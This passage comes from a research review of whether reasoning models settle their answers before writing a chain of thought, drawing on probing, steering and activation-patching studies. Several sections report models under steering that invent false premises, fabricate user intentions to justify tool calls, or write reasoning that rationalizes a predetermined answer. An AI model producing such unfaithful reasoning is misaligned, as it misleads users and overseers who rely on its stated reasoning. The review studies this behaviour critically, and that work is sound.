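GPT-OSS 20B can also have information about its decisions before it thinks. Esakkiraja and colleagues included it in their tool experiments, at medium and high reasoning effort, and again found that its decisions were highly predictable before the thinking and then became less so. But the early readings agreed with the final ones less often than in the other two models. The two studies used different tasks and different probes, and either difference could explain why one found so much more than the other. Running logistic regression and a text baseline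 on both sets of prompts would show whether the tool prompts simply reveal more about the decision.

### When the answer stops changing

Forcing a model to answer at many points in its thinking can also show when its answer becomes fixed. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the thinking after every sentence, made the model answer at once, and recorded its confidence in that answer. They call the sentence that raised the confidence most the commitment boundary. For example, if the confidence after successive sentences is 0.30, 0.35, 0.32, 0.90 and 0.93, the boundary is the fourth sentence.

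Every response has a largest increase in confidence, so it suggests a real boundary only if it is much larger than the others. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence was usually close to either its level without reasoning or its level after the full reasoning.

The position of the boundary depended more on the model than on the task. Across maths, logic and science problems, it came after 13% to 23% of the thinking in Google's Gemma 4 26B and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS 20B. In some responses, the model gave other answers with fairly high confidence before the boundary and later dropped them. On maths problems, these responses were more than twice as long as those in which the model went straight to the final answer.

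Scalena and colleagues then tested whether the text on each side of the boundary mattered, by changing numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition maths problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut off the rest, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it did so in 95%. The second test was easier, because the model could still see the unchanged reasoning from before the boundary. That test shows that the model doesn't need the later text to reach its answer, but it doesn't rule out that the later text could sometimes change the answer.

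Gemma 4's boundary at 13% can't show how often the model nearly has its answer when it starts to think, because of how the researchers selected responses. They excluded every response where the model answered correctly without reasoning, as well as those where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This removed most of the cases where the model had its answer from the start, so the boundary positions describe only questions on which it needed some of its thinking. The positions also depend on forcing, and Scalena and colleagues point out that the added words push the model to commit to an answer when it might have kept deliberating.

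*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* gives the clearest case of an answer that is absent at the start. Its probe is a small network that predicts the final answer from the model's state at one token. The researchers used it on Qwen3-32B in thinking mode and on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained by reinforcement learning on the study's own tasks. In the Parity task, the model must decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Without reasoning, both models did little better than chance. The table shows the probability the probe assigned to the final answer just after the model counted each of the last few digits.

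| Model | Third from last | Second from last | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the tasks | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

These readings are expected if the model counts as it goes, because the last digit can always turn an even count into an odd one. On a second task, deciding whether two points lie on the same loop, the answer became readable only once the model had traced a complete path or loop. The study concludes that models rarely represent a precise answer more than a step or two before they finish.

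The same probe did find early answers on easier questions. The researchers counted how often its confidence reached a set threshold within the first five tokens of the thinking. That threshold is roughly equivalent to a 91% probability for one answer if a single alternative gets the rest.

| Model | Parity (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) | MMLU (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the tasks | 0 | 40.2 | 30.4 | 7 |
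| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 1.2 |

When the models skipped their reasoning on these questions, average accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, so the confident readings were mostly a good sign that the reasoning wasn't needed. The contrast between MMLU and GPQA matches the one Boppana and colleagues found in DeepSeek-R1. The probe's best early guesses were still less accurate than the answers the models gave when asked to respond without thinking. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* interprets this to mean that the early state holds only a rough impression of the answer. But the probe reads a single token, and such probes fail elsewhere in the thinking, which suggests that it may have missed information held at other tokens.

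The model with the most confident early readings had been trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning, so this training evidently doesn't prevent early answers. That model had also been trained on the same kinds of questions and wrote much shorter reasoning than Qwen3-32B. The study has no probe results for Qwen2.5-7B before this training, so it can't show whether the training made early answers more or less common.

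## Testing whether the early answer causes the final one

A probe score can't show whether an early answer affects the final one, so researchers also change the activations and see whether the final answer changes. The design of this test matters because an early answer could affect the final one in more than one way.

### Possible routes

When a model states its final answer, its attention heads can still read the vectors of the prompt tokens. An early answer at the colon can therefore influence the final answer directly, whatever the reasoning in between contains. It can also influence it indirectly through the text, by leading the model to write reasons for "yes" that then produce a "yes". Or it may have no effect, and the model gets its final answer from the written reasoning alone.

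In an invented example, a model normally answers "yes" to each of 100 questions after a short CoT. For each question, the researcher has a replacement pre-reasoning state with the early answer "no" and a replacement text that argues for "no" but stops before stating an answer. The table shows how many answers would change to "no" if only one route existed.

| Edit | State directly to answer | State through the text | Text alone |
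|---|---|---|---|
| New state, original text kept | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| New state, model writes its own text | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Original state, new text | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Real results would be mixed. Suppose the three edits changed 20, 65 and 70 answers, respectively. The direct route would be enough to change the answers to 20 questions, and at least 45 other answers would change only if the model could also rewrite its reasoning. The third result would show that the answer usually follows the text, but not whether an early answer had shaped that text.

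Statisticians call this kind of comparison causal mediation analysis. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies it to hints in the prompt, such as an answer attributed to a professor, and separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain of thought. The reasoning a model wrote after seeing a hint affected its answer even when the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The same analysis would work with an edited activation in place of the hint.

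### Steering on the yes-or-no tasks

Cox and colleagues steered their five instruction-tuned models with the direction w from their difference-of-means probe. At the layer where the probe did best, they changed the residual stream at each token t after the prompt to

x′ₜ = xₜ + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They started from questions the model had answered correctly, pushed towards the wrong answer, and raised the size of α from 2 to 20 in steps of 2. These changes are large, because w is the difference between the average "yes" state and the average "no" state, so α = 1 would already turn one average into the other. Even the weakest setting shifted the state by twice that difference at every token.

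Any large enough disturbance can change an answer, so as a control the researchers also steered in random directions perpendicular to w and of the same length. If w were (3, 4), for example, the control could be (4, −3). They drew a new direction for each of 50 test questions and used the same range of strengths as for w.

The probe direction flipped more answers than the control for every model and task, but the control's flip rate generally levelled off at around 50%. Cox and colleagues point out that a model that can no longer reason about a yes-or-no question will guess, and so flip its answer about half the time. Only flip rates well above 50% are therefore clear evidence of a push towards one answer. The gap between the probe direction and the control was widest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because the control's random directions had less effect on these larger models. The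 control questions also included some that the model had originally got wrong. Those answers were probably easier to flip, so the comparison may understate the difference.

Cox and colleagues report in their abstract that steering flips the answer in over 50% of cases. A single percentage doesn't describe the result well, because the rate depends on the steering strength α, and strong steering often produced responses without a readable answer, which the researchers excluded.

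The choice of tokens is a bigger problem. According to the formula, the researchers steered only the tokens after the colon, including those that state the final answer. They never changed the pre-reasoning state at the colon, so the model could still read the original early answer there. The experiment shows that this direction can influence the final answer, but not that the early answer at the colon normally does.

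### What the models wrote when steered

Cox and colleagues tried to identify the route by reading the steered text. They used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each wrong response contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed from its premises. This gives two patterns of particular interest:

- In confabulation, the model states something false that supports the new answer. Steered towards "yes", Gemma 2 9B wrote that De'Aaron Fox is a basketball player and that the bicycle kick, a soccer move, is common in basketball. It concluded that a sentence about Fox scoring with one was plausible.
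- In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. The same model wrote that Frederik Andersen is a hockey player and that crossing the blue line is a hockey term, then called a sentence about Andersen crossing the blue line implausible.

Both examples come from an earlier write-up of the project, in which Cox and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 classed 34 of 69 responses to sports questions as non-entailment and 31 as confabulation. In the larger study, many responses had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Cox and colleagues call this combination hallucination, and it became more common as they steered harder.

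As a consistency check, the judge classified 200 responses twice. In the first round, it labeled 108 as hallucinations, 47 as confabulations, 40 as non-entailments and 5 as sound reasoning, which should be impossible when the answer is wrong. It gave the same label both times for 81.5% of the responses. Two unrelated sets of labels with these frequencies would agree about 41% of the time, so the judge was fairly consistent. Its labels could still be wrong, since it could make the same mistake twice. Over half of the sample was labeled hallucination, so a breakdown in the model's reasoning must explain a good part of what happened under steering.

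Cox and colleagues argue that non-entailment reveals the direct route. If steering had changed the answer by changing the reasoning, they say, the reasoning should support the new answer, but in these cases it remains correct. However, steering would produce the same pattern if it acted directly on the final words, without any early answer. The model could write two true premises despite the steering, which could then change the last line from "Yes, the sentence is plausible" to "No, the sentence is implausible". When the researchers converted the probe directions into tokens, the directions favoured words such as "unacceptable" and "impossible", so some direct influence on the wording is likely.

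Confabulation is better evidence that the effect can pass through the text. Cox and colleagues concluded that when steered from "no" to "yes", the model was probably planning its reasons to support a predetermined answer. Steering could instead have corrupted the model's knowledge, so that it reasoned honestly from false facts. They thought this unlikely because the model had to invent premises that fit together, and it used many different sports to do so.

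The printed examples allow a simpler explanation. In all three confabulations from the sports questions, the model first names the athlete's sport correctly and then wrongly assigns the action to that sport. When it writes about the bicycle kick, "basketball" is already in the text, so steering towards "plausible" at that token could favour repeating the sport without any plan for the whole argument. A researcher could test this by steering only until the first premise is complete and checking whether the second is still false.

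### The weak result on GPT-OSS 20B

On GPT-OSS 20B, flip rates were low for both the probe direction and the control, even on Anachronisms, the only task where the model's probe did well. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model's final answer depend more on its written reasoning and less on the early answer.

That may be right, but a failure to steer is hard to interpret. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their own steering experiments because they thought this design called for a different technique. The low flip rate for random directions also suggests the model is hard to disturb in general.

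The weak result on Anachronisms would be more convincing with a positive control, such as successfully steering another behaviour in GPT-OSS 20B. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) includes such a control for Llama-3.1-8B. It reports 29 attempts to make the model more accurate by steering, with almost no change in accuracy. Steering did change the model's tendency to refuse requests, so the code could evidently change behaviour.

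### Steering decisions about tools

Other reasoning models do respond to steering. Esakkiraja and colleagues built a vector from the average difference between the pre-reasoning states that led to a tool call and those that didn't. They added it at strengths (α) between 4 and 12, or between 10 and 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where the activations were much larger. Each cell below gives the percentage of 100 held-out requests on which the decision flipped at each of the three strengths, weakest first.

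| Model | Benchmark | Tool call to no call (%) | No call to tool call (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 10, 26, 49 | 16, 38, 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 6, 12, 26 | 11, 32, 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 10, 9, 11 | 3, 13, 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 9, 27, 58 | 29, 52, 79 |

As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a vector for a different decision, whether a statement in a logic problem was true or false. It flipped none of the tool decisions in any model or benchmark, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the flips produced by the tool-decision vector. However, they tested only one unrelated vector, whereas Cox and colleagues drew a new random direction for every question.

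Like Cox and colleagues, they changed more than the pre-reasoning state. They applied the vector both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated its response, so the vector could act directly on the decision token.

Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned first, which suggests that the reasoning text contributed to the change in its decisions. At the highest strength on When2Call, steering produced a tool call in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. If the vector worked only by acting directly on the decision, reasoning should have made little difference. The vector's effect may have accumulated over hundreds of steered tokens, or the text the model wrote may have led it to the new decision. Steering only the prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

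Steering also usually made the reasoning longer. The researchers grouped the results at the highest strength by model, benchmark, direction of steering and whether the decision flipped. Average length increased in 13 of these 16 groups and more than doubled in three. For every combination of model, benchmark and direction, the requests whose decisions flipped already had longer reasoning on average before steering than those whose decisions didn't. The decisions on these requests may have been less firm to begin with, or the longer text may have given the vector more tokens to act on.

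Two language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with the original and assigned it to one of six categories. The table counts the flipped decisions on which both models agreed.

| What changed in the steered response | Steered towards a tool call | Steered away from one |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, values or user intentions | 108 | 4 |
| Noted a constraint, then dismissed it | 48 | 0 |
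| Wavered between the two actions | 4 | 32 |
| Hedged or reconsidered at length | 0 | 29 |
| Argued smoothly for the other action | 1 | 23 |
| Total | 161 | 88 |

Given the request for "Baby Shark", Qwen3-4B under steering noted that the user wanted music and that its only tool changes the volume, but it dismissed this constraint and concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. In an opposite case, the user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton. The model originally called the search tool straight away, but under steering it questioned whether the city needed a state after it and ended by asking for more information.

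Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret such responses as rationalizations of the steered decision. But the task itself explains part of the large difference between the two columns. In the first column, the model originally didn't call a tool, often because no tool fitted or some detail was missing. If it calls one anyway, it has to invent the detail or ignore the mismatch. It can avoid a call without inventing anything, because it can always ask another question. The researchers also told the judges which way they had steered the model, which could have influenced the labels.

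### Swapping activations between problems

Kudo and colleagues used activation patching on arithmetic problems, replacing some of the activations in one run with those saved from another. Unlike steering with a large α, patching inserts only values that the model produces. They found that the final answer depended on the reasoning and hardly at all on the prompt.

Suppose the model is solving "A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3; A = ?", whose answer is 6. The researchers take activations from its run on "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4; A = ?", whose answer is 7, and insert them at the matching tokens. If the model now answers 7, the replaced activations carried the information that determined the answer. The researchers replaced activations for one equation and four layers at a time, across 2,000 problems.

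In Qwen2.5-7B, patching within the reasoning often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, while patching the prompt had little effect. Patching the last steps had the largest effect. For example, patching the model's own "B = 2 + 3" helped change the value it wrote just afterward in "B = 5", but patching the same equation in the prompt did almost nothing. Other model families showed a weak link between the prompt and this intermediate value. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models calculate as they write and that the chain of thought faithfully reflects that calculation.

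The test covers only the prompt's direct effect on the token being tested. The researchers kept the written text fixed up to that token, so changing the prompt state could not change the written reasoning. They state that the prompt's effects on the text are outside the scope of their study. The fixed text also repeats the original problem's equations, which gives the model a second source for the same numbers. The prompt state might have had more effect without that copy.

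The result is consistent with the steering experiments. In these problems, the probes found almost no sign of the final answer before the reasoning, so there was probably no early answer to transfer. The patching also shows that the model made little direct use of anything else in the prompt once it had written out the steps.

*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) describes a version of this test that does not need matched arithmetic problems. It takes activations from a run without a CoT, inserts them at the CoT tokens of a normal run, and measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls:

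drop = max(0, log P(answer in the normal run) − log P(answer after patching))

As a placebo, it patches the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the CoT. If patching the CoT lowers the probability no more than the placebo does, the answer probably doesn't rely much on the activations at the CoT tokens. A large drop would show that the answer does rely on them, but the early answer could still have shaped what the model wrote in the CoT.

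### Edits near the end of the prompt

The main objection to the steering experiments is that steering could directly push the words of the final answer. A change confined to the prompt avoids this problem. A 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs...*, identifies a suitable place for such a change. In three model families, it finds a "correctness direction" in the last few tokens of each answer option and the delimiter that follows. This direction appears to represent the model's estimate of how likely that option is to be correct.

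Steering with this direction led the models to confabulate a CoT in support of the chosen option, as we would expect if an early answer influences the final one through the CoT. The study found less post-hoc reasoning on questions that need step-by-step mathematics, which fits the results of Kudo and colleagues. But the correctness direction represents a judgement about one option rather than a choice among all of them, so the model may use it to reach an early answer, and it may not be the early answer itself.

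Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, edited only one vector, at the last token of the prompt. They gave Qwen3-8B pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function, for instance, but answered in text when asked to "discuss" one. They averaged the difference between the model's layer 24 states for the two requests to get a vector for the decision.

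Adding this vector once, at its natural size, produced a tool call for every held-out request that had previously led to text. Subtracting it removed every tool call from the other half. In long conversations with many available tools, the same vector added calls at 70.0% of the points tested and removed 36.7%, compared with 0.0% and 1.5% for a random vector of the same length. So changing a single state at the end of the prompt can control a decision, without the much larger changes at every token that the other studies used.

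However, the model was not in thinking mode, and when it calls a tool, its first token is a special marker. Deciding whether to call a tool therefore meant choosing the next token, so the experiment can't show whether an early decision would last through a chain of reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026) also edits only the last prompt token, but it inserts activations from the model's reasoning. It uses a method from *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026). The researchers have the model write a chain of thought and save its activations. They then ask the same question with instructions to answer immediately, and replace the state at the last prompt token with one of the saved states. In the later study, 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B led to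 the correct answer.

For each question, the researchers averaged the states that had worked and subtracted half the average of those that had failed. They then turned the last prompt state to point in the resulting direction, without changing its length, and let the model continue. The table shows average accuracy over 25 tasks.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, no edit | 46 | 52 |
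| Normal CoT | 69 | 77 |
| Turned in the question's own direction | 85 | 86 |
| Turned towards the average failed state | 9 | 16 |
| Turned in the average direction for the task | 46 | 50 |

One edit before the first word can evidently change what the model answers. But the researchers used the correct answers to select the states, so the 85% and 86% don't mean that the model had a better answer hidden at the end of the prompt. On a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes", any saved state that pushes the model towards "yes" would count as a success, so the direction contains the researchers' knowledge of the answer. An attempt to predict the direction from the prompt alone gave no better accuracy than making no edit.

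The edit didn't always supply a finished answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama was right 9% of the time when it had to answer immediately. After the edit, it was right about as often as with a chain of thought, but it wrote an average of 39 tokens, including short calculations such as $21 + $50 = $71, despite the instruction to show no steps. The edit seems to have started the model on the right calculation, which it then completed in writing.

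### An edit to the pre-reasoning state alone

A decisive experiment would combine the single edit used by Gong and colleagues with the free reasoning allowed by Cox and colleagues. The researcher would change the early answer only at the colon, then let the model write its CoT and final answer.

Replacing the whole state with one from another question would be a poor choice, because it would also bring over information about another athlete and another action. It is better to change only the part that the probe reads. Let u be the probe direction w divided by its length, and let m be the average value of x · u among training states that led to "no". The edited state is

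x′ = x + (m − x · u)u

In the earlier two-component example, u is (0.6, 0.8), and the two "no" states, (2, 0) and (0, 2), give m = 1.4. The "yes" state (5, 4) has x · u = 6.2, so the edit moves it to (2.12, 0.16). It now has a typical "no" value along the probe direction, and its component at right angles to that direction is unchanged.

After making the edit, the researcher should force the model to answer before it reasons. If the forced answer is still "yes", the edit probably hasn't changed the early answer, perhaps because other prompt tokens or later layers also encode it. The researcher then has to edit more tokens or layers before a negative result is informative. Kirin steered a small model at only the last prompt token and found that the effect lasted about 32 tokens. An edit could therefore fade before a long CoT ends, unless it has already changed the text. Kirin's steering changed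 the model's outputs without making them more accurate, but the experiment used only six tasks per setting and a direction for correctness, not for a particular answer.

If the edit does change the forced answer, two runs on each question would help show whether the early answer affects the final one directly or through the reasoning text. In one run, the model writes new reasoning from the edited state. In the other, the researcher keeps the edit but supplies the original reasoning, cut off before it states the answer, and lets the model finish. If the final answer flips in both runs, the early answer can affect it directly. If it flips only when the model writes new reasoning, the effect depends on the change in the text. Each run also needs two controls on the same questions, one with a random edit of the same size and one with no edit, because a model that samples its words will sometimes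 change its answer anyway.

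## When the reasoning changes the answer

Because every run on a question starts from the same pre-reasoning state, a probe there can at best predict the model's most frequent answer. Its highest possible accuracy is the probability of each question's most likely answer, averaged over the N questions:

ceiling = (1/N) × Σ over questions q of max over answers a of P(a | q)

Suppose a model always answers 60% of the questions the same way, splits 80/20 on another 30%, and splits 50/50 on the last 10%. The ceiling is

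0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.89

The AUC also has a ceiling, which is about 0.965 for any probe on this mix if the questions in each group lean towards "yes" and "no" equally often. The best probe on the sports questions reached 0.961, so a score like that may leave little room for improvement. The AUCs of 0.988 to 1.000 on Anachronisms are possible only if the answers to nearly all of those questions hardly vary between runs.

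To estimate the ceiling, a researcher has to run each question several times. The share of the most common answer in one small batch overestimates the ceiling. When two answers are equally likely, the more common one in ten runs has an average share of 62%. It is safer to find the most common answer in one batch and count how often it occurs in another.

The ceiling also depends on the sampling settings. Sarfati and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model ten times on each of 296 questions at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. As the temperature rose across that range, the share of runs that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%. Accuracy stayed near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6.

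When two runs on the same prompt end in different answers, the difference arose after the prompt, either in the reasoning or only in the random sampling of the answer word at the end. Resampling the answer several times with the reasoning held fixed would distinguish the two. Agreement between runs, however, is not evidence that the model had an answer before it reasoned. Kudo and colleagues' models solved nearly all their arithmetic problems, so their answers hardly varied, yet the probes found almost no trace of those answers before the reasoning.

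### Deleting the reasoning and contradicting it

Besides their ellipsis test, which deletes the reasoning, Cox and colleagues ran a second test on the same five models, again using 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task. They replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, in which GPT-5 had changed as few words as possible to imply the opposite answer. The new text never stated that answer, which left the model a chance to recover.

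The table gives averages over the five models, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Task | Average probe AUC | Answers changed by deletion (%) | Answers changed by misleading text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 7 (2 to 14) | 68 (52 to 78) |
| Social Chemistry | 0.996 | 1 (0 to 2) | 18 (10 to 38) |
| Sports | 0.910 | 24 (10 to 52) | 36 (16 to 54) |
| Logical Deduction | 0.748 | 6 (0 to 20) | 32 (18 to 40) |

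The models rarely needed their reasoning on Anachronisms, but changing a few words of that reasoning reversed most of their answers. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that later text can override it.

A probe's AUC is a poor guide to how easily misleading text changes the model's answer. The probes did equally well on Anachronisms and Social Chemistry, but misleading text changed nearly four times as many answers on Anachronisms. This may be because the AUC measures only ranking, so it can be near 1 whether the model leans strongly or weakly towards its answers. The misleading texts may also have been more persuasive on some tasks than on others. On Logical Deduction, for instance, the prompt states the order of the objects, so the model can check the altered reasoning against it.

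With 50 answers per combination, each percentage has a standard error of up to 7 points. Another sign that the ellipsis itself disturbs some models is that Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 32% of its answers to the sports questions when the reasoning was removed, but only 16% when the reasoning pointed the wrong way.

Reasoning models also follow substituted text. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS 20B move through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They gave the model the prompt from one decision with part of its reasoning from another, then forced it to choose a move. On average, it gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move it had originally made after the substituted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from the prompt.

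*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a similar test with Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether to move files that might be locked. The researchers wrote two versions of each prompt, differing only in whether one file started out locked. When they supplied reasoning written for the unlocked version, the model moved the locked file in 39 pairs. When they kept the reasoning and changed the prompt, the decision changed in at most two pairs. One decision changed when they edited only the sentences that state whether the file is locked, so the model seems to have relied on the rest of the reasoning too.

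These experiments show that the reasoning text can change the answer, but not how often it does so in an ordinary run, where the model writes its own reasoning, which may rarely contradict its early answer.

### When reasoning makes the answers worse

In one case, a model's own reasoning seemed to change many of its answers. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got 77.6% of the 500 Anachronisms test questions right without a chain of thought and 67.2% with one, a net loss of 52 correct answers. The prompts also differed in their worked examples and instructions, so the reasoning may not have caused the whole drop.

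The probe for this model still had an AUC of 0.988 for the answers given after reasoning, even though reasoning changed at least a tenth of them. This can happen if reasoning pushes every question toward the same answer. Suppose the model reports an anachronism when its internal score exceeds 0.5, and reasoning lowers that threshold to 0.3. Questions with scores between 0.3 and 0.5 then change from "no" to "yes", but a probe that reads the score still ranks every "yes" above every "no". The AUC alone would not reveal this change, but comparing the share of "yes" answers with and without reasoning would.

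Reasoning can also weaken a correct answer without changing it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put an error into one step of the reasoning, removed all the later steps, and measured the model's margin, which is the gap between its scores for the correct answer and for the best alternative. They express the result as the percentage of the original margin that was lost:

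loss = 100 × (margin with intact reasoning − margin after the error) / |margin with intact reasoning|

On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic questions, adding an error to the reasoning and removing the later steps reduced Llama-3.1-8B's margin for the correct answer by 84% on average. Gemma 2 9B's margin grew by 52.5% after the same change, and it got 99% of the questions right with its reasoning intact. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's reasoning was a rationalization of an answer it already had. But removing the later steps also shortened the text, which could explain the larger margin. On school maths problems, the same change removed more than 96% of the margin in both Llama and a DeepSeek coding model, which fits the other evidence that arithmetic depends on the written steps.

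### Forecasts that reasoning mostly confirms

No calculation gives the answer to a question about a future event, and a model can often pick a plausible answer from the news articles in its prompt. Sarfati and colleagues ran a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model on such questions ten times with reasoning and ten times without. The answer it gave when forced to skip reasoning matched its most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two newer sets.

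The model's stated confidence was also similar with and without reasoning. Across the test questions, the rank correlation between the two was 0.90.

The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to different answers before and after reasoning. On two-thirds of the questions, reasoning raised the probability of the leading answer. When the answer the model was forced to give before reasoning was wrong, it gave the same wrong answer afterward 72% of the time, a different wrong answer about 24% of the time, and the correct answer only 4% of the time. The correct answer was usually missing from the model's initial list of candidates. Reasoning raised accuracy on the test questions by 1.9 points.

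They also measured how widely the model spread its probability before reasoning. They took its eight most likely answers, rescaled their probabilities p₁ to p₈ to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 2.08 when all eight are equally likely. The table divides the 302 test questions into thirds by H.

| Spread before reasoning | Accuracy, forced answer (%) | Accuracy after reasoning (%) |
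|---|---|---|
| Low | 54 | 56 |
| Middle | 35 | 39 |
| High | 9 | 13 |

The gain from reasoning is 4 points in both the middle and top thirds, although Sarfati and colleagues argue that reasoning helps only in the middle third. With about 100 questions per row, differences this small can't show where reasoning helps. Still, a classifier that used the spread to decide when to skip the reasoning cut the generated text by 30% to 47%, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

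All of this evidence comes from forced answers, which can't show that the model had already computed its forecast. The study's probes predict only whether a forecast will be correct, so the study didn't read the forecasts themselves from the activations. For at least about a third of the questions, the model's most common answer after reasoning differed from the forced one. Some of those mismatches must be due to chance, since two batches of ten ordinary runs wouldn't always have the same most common answer either.

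### How often the answer moves along the way

Comparing only the first and last answers misses changes that the model later reverses. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of the thinking, in four Qwen3 models and in GPT-OSS 20B at two levels of reasoning effort. Many changes lasted only a sentence or two, so they also counted separately the changes in which the new answer lasted for several sentences. The table gives the range across the six combinations of model and setting.

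| Task | Responses whose forced answer never changed (%) | Changes per response | Lasting changes per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of several tools | 87 to 99 | 0.02 to 0.79 | 0 to 0.08 |
| Writing a search query | 54 to 88 | 0.17 to 0.91 | 0 to 0.41 |
| Four-option exam questions | 50 to 68 | 2.2 to 4.3 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Maths with numeric answers | 8 to 31 | 6.8 to 13.8 | 1.1 to 2.7 |

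Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's answer changes on only 32% of questions. That average depends on the mix of tasks. The answer changed at least once on most maths problems, which made up just 500 of the 3,500 questions, but stayed the same throughout on most tool choices. Because most tool choices were stable, it is also a little less likely that the dip Esakkiraja and colleagues found early in the thinking was real indecision, though their models faced a different choice.

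Okcu and colleagues tracked GPT-OSS 20B's preferred move in the grid through 1,276 decisions. The probability of the move it eventually made averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four directions, and 0.92 in the last quarter. The rise was nearly the same in the part of the reasoning before the model first proposed a move, so the model wasn't just repeating a move it had already written. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, usually about halfway through. If six changes fell at random points, the last would come about 86% of the way through, so the changes were concentrated early.

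Few changes of preferred move followed the discovery of a mistake. The researchers also asked the model about the state of the grid, such as whether it was holding the key. Any of these reports went from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, in only 14 of the 682 changes. A change could also make the decision worse by replacing one of the best available moves with a poorer one.

Scalena and colleagues found that separate runs on the same maths problem tend to pass through the same wrong guesses. In the median pair of GPT-OSS 20B runs, 71% of the wrong guesses that occurred in either run occurred in both. These guesses are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in sampling. The model may lean towards them early and correct them as it reasons, or they may be intermediate results that most solutions pass through. Being able to read the first wrong guess from the model's activations before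 it reasons would support the first explanation.

### Backtracking and the probe's confidence

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". If the answer is already settled, these phrases may have no effect. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label three kinds of turning point in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU-Redux. They then compared the 215 responses in which the probe was at least 90% confident throughout with the other 307.

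| Turning point | Per step, steadily confident responses | Per step, other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering an earlier step | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Sudden realization | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 |

Turning points were about half as frequent per step in the confident responses, and the difference was similar for GPT-OSS 120B (0.053 against 0.096 per step). The researchers conclude that these phrases usually reflect real uncertainty. In their abstract, they write that turning points occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. This overstates a difference of about two to one, since even the steadily confident responses had one turning point every 50 steps.

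The comparison is also between different questions, so a hard question could make the probe less confident and the text more hesitant without any "wait" changing the answer. To check the timing, Boppana and colleagues looked for turning points within ten steps of a large shift in the probe's reading. DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after such a shift as at other times on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS showed a different pattern, and the results varied with the window and the size of shift required. So the phrases are a sign that a response is uncertain, but they don't reliably show when its answer changes.

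Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses show the extremes. One answers a question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe was over 90% confident of option B as soon as the prompt ended, and its confidence did not change while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

The other question is what Python 3 prints for a command written in Python 2 style. In Python 2, the command prints the first item in a list of values, but in Python 3 it fails because it lacks parentheses. The probe rated the Python 2 answer most likely from the start, and its confidence reached 90% once the model had gone through each option. At step 38, the model began to discuss the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's reading switched to a new answer. The 90% reading was therefore wrong about the final answer, as about one in ten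 such readings should be even when a probe is well calibrated.

### A starting leaning plus evidence

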